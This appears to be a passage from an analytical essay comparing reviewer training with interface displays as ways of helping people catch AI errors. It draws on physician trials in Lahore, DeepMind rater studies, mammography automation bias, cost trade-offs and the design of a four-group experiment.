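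The 14-point drop from wrong advice and the 7.6-point gain from the display can't be compared directly, because the two Lahore trials used different scoring systems. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the display made up for a little over half of the drop. In the first trial, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best final diagnosis earned 2 points, the same as a good piece of supporting evidence. In the second, it earned 18 points and a piece of evidence earned 1. A physician who reasoned well but settled on the wrong diagnosis would score much lower under the second system. The trials also differed in the model, the physicians and the minimum length of training (20 hours in the first, 10 in the second).

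### Weighing the two remedies

None of the 100 experiments in Fasolo's review compared training directly with a change to the task, and neither Lahore trial assigned anyone to training. Comparing the two therefore relies on separate studies, where the size of an effect depends heavily on the starting point. Converted in the same way as before, the gain from DeepMind's quotations was 0.16 standard deviations, about the same as the trauma game's. The gain from Buçinca's forcing designs when the AI was wrong was 0.80, but a remedy can look powerful because the ordinary display is so bad. Those designs mostly reduced errors that the AI's own suggestions had caused, and people with no AI still did much better.

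The two remedies also differ in how long their effects last. The debiasing games lost about a quarter of their effect in two or three months, and the trauma programme included repeat sessions, although only about two thirds of the physicians took all four. Routine work with AI may also erode skill. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, reviewers may need regular practice without AI to maintain theirs.

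A display is there for every case, so reviewers don't have to remember it, but its effect can still disappear. DeepMind's quotations helped the raters at first but made no clear difference once the raters had more practice, and people may stop noticing a warning that they see all day. An organisation has to retest both training and displays, and retesting is easier to forget with a display because nothing on the screen has changed.

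The case for training is stronger when reviewers face different kinds of error. *Debiasing Decisions* notes that critics of choice architecture say it reduces bias in one setting at a time. A screen that marks unsupported dates won't help a reviewer spot a misleading chart, but a reviewer who has learned to look for evidence against an answer can try that on both. In the racing case, students applied a lesson about cakes and missing neighbours to engine failures, but most still chose to race. Looking for contrary evidence also does little for someone who can't recognise it, such as a layperson checking an answer about surgery.

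### What each costs

*Debiasing Decisions* argues that a game or video is expensive to make but costs very little for each extra person. That is true of the production cost, but the trainee's time is a cost as well. A display takes up time too, a little on every case. If training takes *T* seconds and its effect lasts for *n* cases, and a display adds *t* seconds to each case, training takes less of the reviewer's time when

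$$\frac{T}{n} < t$$

If a display adds 30 seconds per case, a one-hour game takes as much time as using the display for 120 cases, which a busy reviewer might get through in a day. A 20-hour course takes as much time as using it for 2,400 cases, or twelve days at 200 a day. Even the long course therefore takes less time than the display for someone who reviews all year, but far more for a specialist who reviews a few dozen outputs. If reviewers leave every few months, or a new model makes the lessons out of date, the training applies to fewer cases (*n* shrinks) and the display becomes the better choice.

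DeepMind's displays slowed people down, but the display that combined an agent's full record with a list of requirements may have sped them up. A display also has running costs. The Lahore traffic light needed three models to rate each recommendation, which is a trivial expense for six written cases but a larger one for a million outputs a week.

### When the signal is wrong

A display that tells reviewers where to look can mislead them when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten trained readers from the NHS breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their training hadn't stopped them from searching less well when no prompt appeared.

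That is a 32-point fall in the share of unmarked faults people find, more than double the 15 points in the earlier highlighting example. If highlights raised detection of marked faults by 25 points, as in that example, a 32-point fall for unmarked faults would make highlights harmful overall once more than about 44% of faults were unmarked (25/57). About 53% of the DeepMind fact-checker's errors lay outside its least confident cases. The study can't give a precise figure because it had only ten readers and a test set with unusually many AI errors, and reading a text differs from searching an X-ray. But it shows that the effect on unmarked faults can be large and that experts are susceptible to it.

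Training doesn't depend on a signal for each case, so it can't fail in this way, but it can go wrong more generally. People who have learned to distrust AI may reject sound outputs along with faulty ones. A course full of past errors may also draw attention away from new kinds of error, because the trainer's choice of examples is itself a signal, though a much vaguer one, about where faults are likely to be.

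### Using both

The paper on the debiasing games recommends training alongside better displays, and there is good reason to think the two could help each other. A red light marks a recommendation as doubtful, but the physician still needs medical knowledge to reach a better diagnosis. The Lahore physicians had that knowledge, so when the display made them doubt the AI, they could offer a diagnosis of their own.

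Training and interface changes can also interfere with each other. DeepMind's fullest display became harmful once the raters had more practice, so an organisation that trains its reviewers may have to show them less.

Finding out which of these happens requires an experiment with four groups: neither remedy, training only, the display only, and both. Let *m* be the average score in each group. The question is whether the display helps trained people more or less than it helps untrained people, which is the interaction:

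$$(m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{training}}) - (m_{\text{display}} - m_{\text{neither}})$$

The interaction is a difference between two differences, and chance affects all four averages, so it is much harder to measure than the effect of one remedy. With the same total number of people, the margin of error is twice as wide. The 2026 Lahore trial had 72 physicians and a margin of about 6 points either side. To measure the interaction as precisely, a trial with similar physicians and cases would need four times as many, or 288. Half of them would have to have no AI training before or during the trial. The other half would each spend 10 hours on the course before diagnosing any cases, or 1,440 hours in total.
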